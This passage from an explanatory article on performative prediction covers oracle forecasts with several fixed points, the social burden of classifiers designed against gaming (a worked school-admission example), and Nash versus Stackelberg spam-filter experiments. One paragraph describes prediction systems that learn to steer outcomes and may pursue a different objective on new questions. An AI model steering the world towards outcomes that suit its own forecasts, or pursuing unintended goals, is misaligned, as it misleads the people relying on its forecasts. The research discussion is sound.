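When there are several fixed points, though, the initial forecast can determine which one the oracle reaches. In the bank-run example, a newspaper that repeatedly replaces its forecast with the latest true probability ends at 10 per cent if it starts below 60 per cent, and at 90 per cent if it starts above. Moving the initial guess from 59 to 61 per cent therefore makes a run likely instead of unlikely. The oracle isn't optimizing for either result, but nobody has chosen the better one for the depositors, and anyone who controls the initial guess can control the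 outcome.

Choosing the fixed point with the highest expected score doesn't solve this. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this choice never falls on a fixed point that lies between others, such as 60 per cent here. Squared error gives 10 and 90 per cent the same score, while the exponential rule, which keeps forecasts close to fixed points, favours either the highest or the lowest. Oesterheld and colleagues would prefer an oracle that doesn't consider how to influence the world or, failing that, one that picks good fixed points over bad ones. Most earlier work on oracles tried to remove the influence, for instance by asking for forecasts about hypothetical worlds that the forecast can't affect.

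Which solution a system reaches also depends on how it is trained. Gradient descent on recorded outcomes leads towards fixed points if it converges. But a system that learns the average score each possible forecast earns, and picks the highest-scoring one, finds the performative optimum. Developers could get a similar result by accident if they tried many learning algorithms and kept the one with the highest total score, since this favours algorithms that steer outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues add that even a system trained with the right incentives may pursue a different objective on new questions.

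### The cost to honest applicants

When an institution designs its classifier to anticipate gaming, honest applicants may have to do more to be accepted. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) measures this with the social burden, the average cost of acceptance for people who deserve it. The paper proves that, for a broad class of cost functions, any gain in the institution's accuracy increases the social burden, so the Stackelberg solution, which has the highest accuracy, also has the highest burden.

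The school example shows the trade-off. Fifty of the hundred children are good students, and each extra book costs a family 0.1.

| Threshold | Poor students accepted | Books that good students' families buy | Average cost per good student |
|---|---|---|---|
| **51 (ignores gaming)** | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| **60 (stable)** | 10 | 45 | 0.09 |
| **70 (optimal)** | 0 | 190 | 0.38 |

A threshold above 70 would cost good students even more, but a school that wants accuracy has no reason to choose one.

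The burden can also fall unequally. Suppose a book costs some families 0.2 instead of 0.1, so they will buy at most nine. If the school still uses a threshold of 70, it rejects good students from these families if they have 51 to 60 books at home, but accepts equally good students whose families face the lower cost. A stable threshold of 60 would admit all of these students.

These results assume that everyone games the classifier perfectly. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that Meena Jagadeesan and colleagues found two problems with this assumption in 2021. Among a broad class of assumptions about behaviour, this one leads to optimal rules with the highest social burden. And if some people don't game the classifier at all, there may be no stable model.

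Both problems appear in the school example if 60 per cent of families, spread evenly, never buy extra books and the rest pay 0.1 each. The best threshold then falls from 70 to 51. A school that kept 70 would make 11.4 mistakes on average, all rejections of good students, instead of 7.6. There are also no longer any stable thresholds, so retraining would never settle. Good students whose families don't buy books remain just below any threshold above 51, so the school would do better on its current data by lowering it. At 51, however, enough weak students reach the threshold that the school would do better by raising it.

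The school is also not limited to these two solutions. Zrnic and colleagues found that both sides can sometimes do better when the population leads.

### An early test on spam

Researchers compared the two solutions on real emails before the term "performative prediction" was introduced in machine learning. In *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (2009), Brückner and Scheffer developed filters for a game in which the filter and the senders move simultaneously. In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (2011), they compared a Nash filter with three Stackelberg filters, which assume that senders adapt after seeing the filter. The Nash filter is a stable model because it is the best reply to the changes that senders would make in response to it.

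The Stackelberg filters were based on different assumptions about what senders want. In the worst-case version, senders want to cause the filter as much loss as possible. In the linear version, they want the lowest spam score they can get, and in the logistic version, they gain less from each further reduction once the score is low. The other filters were logistic regression, a standard support vector machine (a method that separates two classes by the widest possible margin), and a support vector machine designed to withstand changes to the messages.

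The emails came from an email provider, public mailing lists, the researchers' own mailboxes and a public spam collection, and each set had between 75,000 and 170,000 messages. Brückner and Scheffer trained each filter 20 times on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages drawn from the oldest 4,000, and tested it on the later ones in chronological order. They reported the F-measure instead of error rates. It combines the share of flagged messages that are spam with the share of spam that the filter flags.

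They divided each test set into 20 parts, which gave 80 comparisons between any two filters. The table counts the comparisons in which a filter did significantly better, then those in which it did significantly worse.

| Filter | Against Nash | Against logistic regression | Against all six others |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash** | – | 72–0 | 288–41 |
| **Stackelberg, logistic** | 16–14 | 57–5 | 243–62 |
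| **Stackelberg, linear** | 17–33 | 48–6 | 198–105 |
| **Stackelberg, worst-case** | 2–57 | 29–0 | 117–198 |

Brückner and Scheffer emphasise that the logistic Stackelberg filter won more often than it lost against every other filter. But it beat the Nash filter in only two comparisons, with no significant difference in the other 50, and the Nash filter had the better overall record. The filters' assumptions about senders mattered more than the order of play, since the worst-case Stackelberg filter did far worse than either of these. The game-based filters took much longer to train than the standard ones, and their advantage shrank as the training set grew.

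Brückner and Scheffer also warn that the Nash filter can be a poor choice. If the game has several equilibria, the filter and the senders may each play a different one, with arbitrarily bad results for both. The assumption of simultaneous moves also fails if a sender can probe the filter before writing. In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) found conditions under which there is only one equilibrium, and tested two Nash filters on spam. Stackelberg filters don't need a unique equilibrium, but they are designed for senders who know the filter completely. That is usually too pessimistic, because email providers don't publish how their filters work.

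The 2011 experiment can't show whether commitment helps, because every filter faced the same old emails. The senders had been reacting to whatever filters were in use when they wrote, so none of the tested filters could change its own data. In terms of the decoupled risk J(a, b), the experiment varied b and kept a fixed. It shows that planning for some reaction makes a filter last longer, but not what would have happened if a provider had deployed that filter. In the reinforcement learning experiments by Chen and Huang and by Basu and colleagues, the environment did react and aiming at the optimum helped, but the researchers had programmed the reaction.
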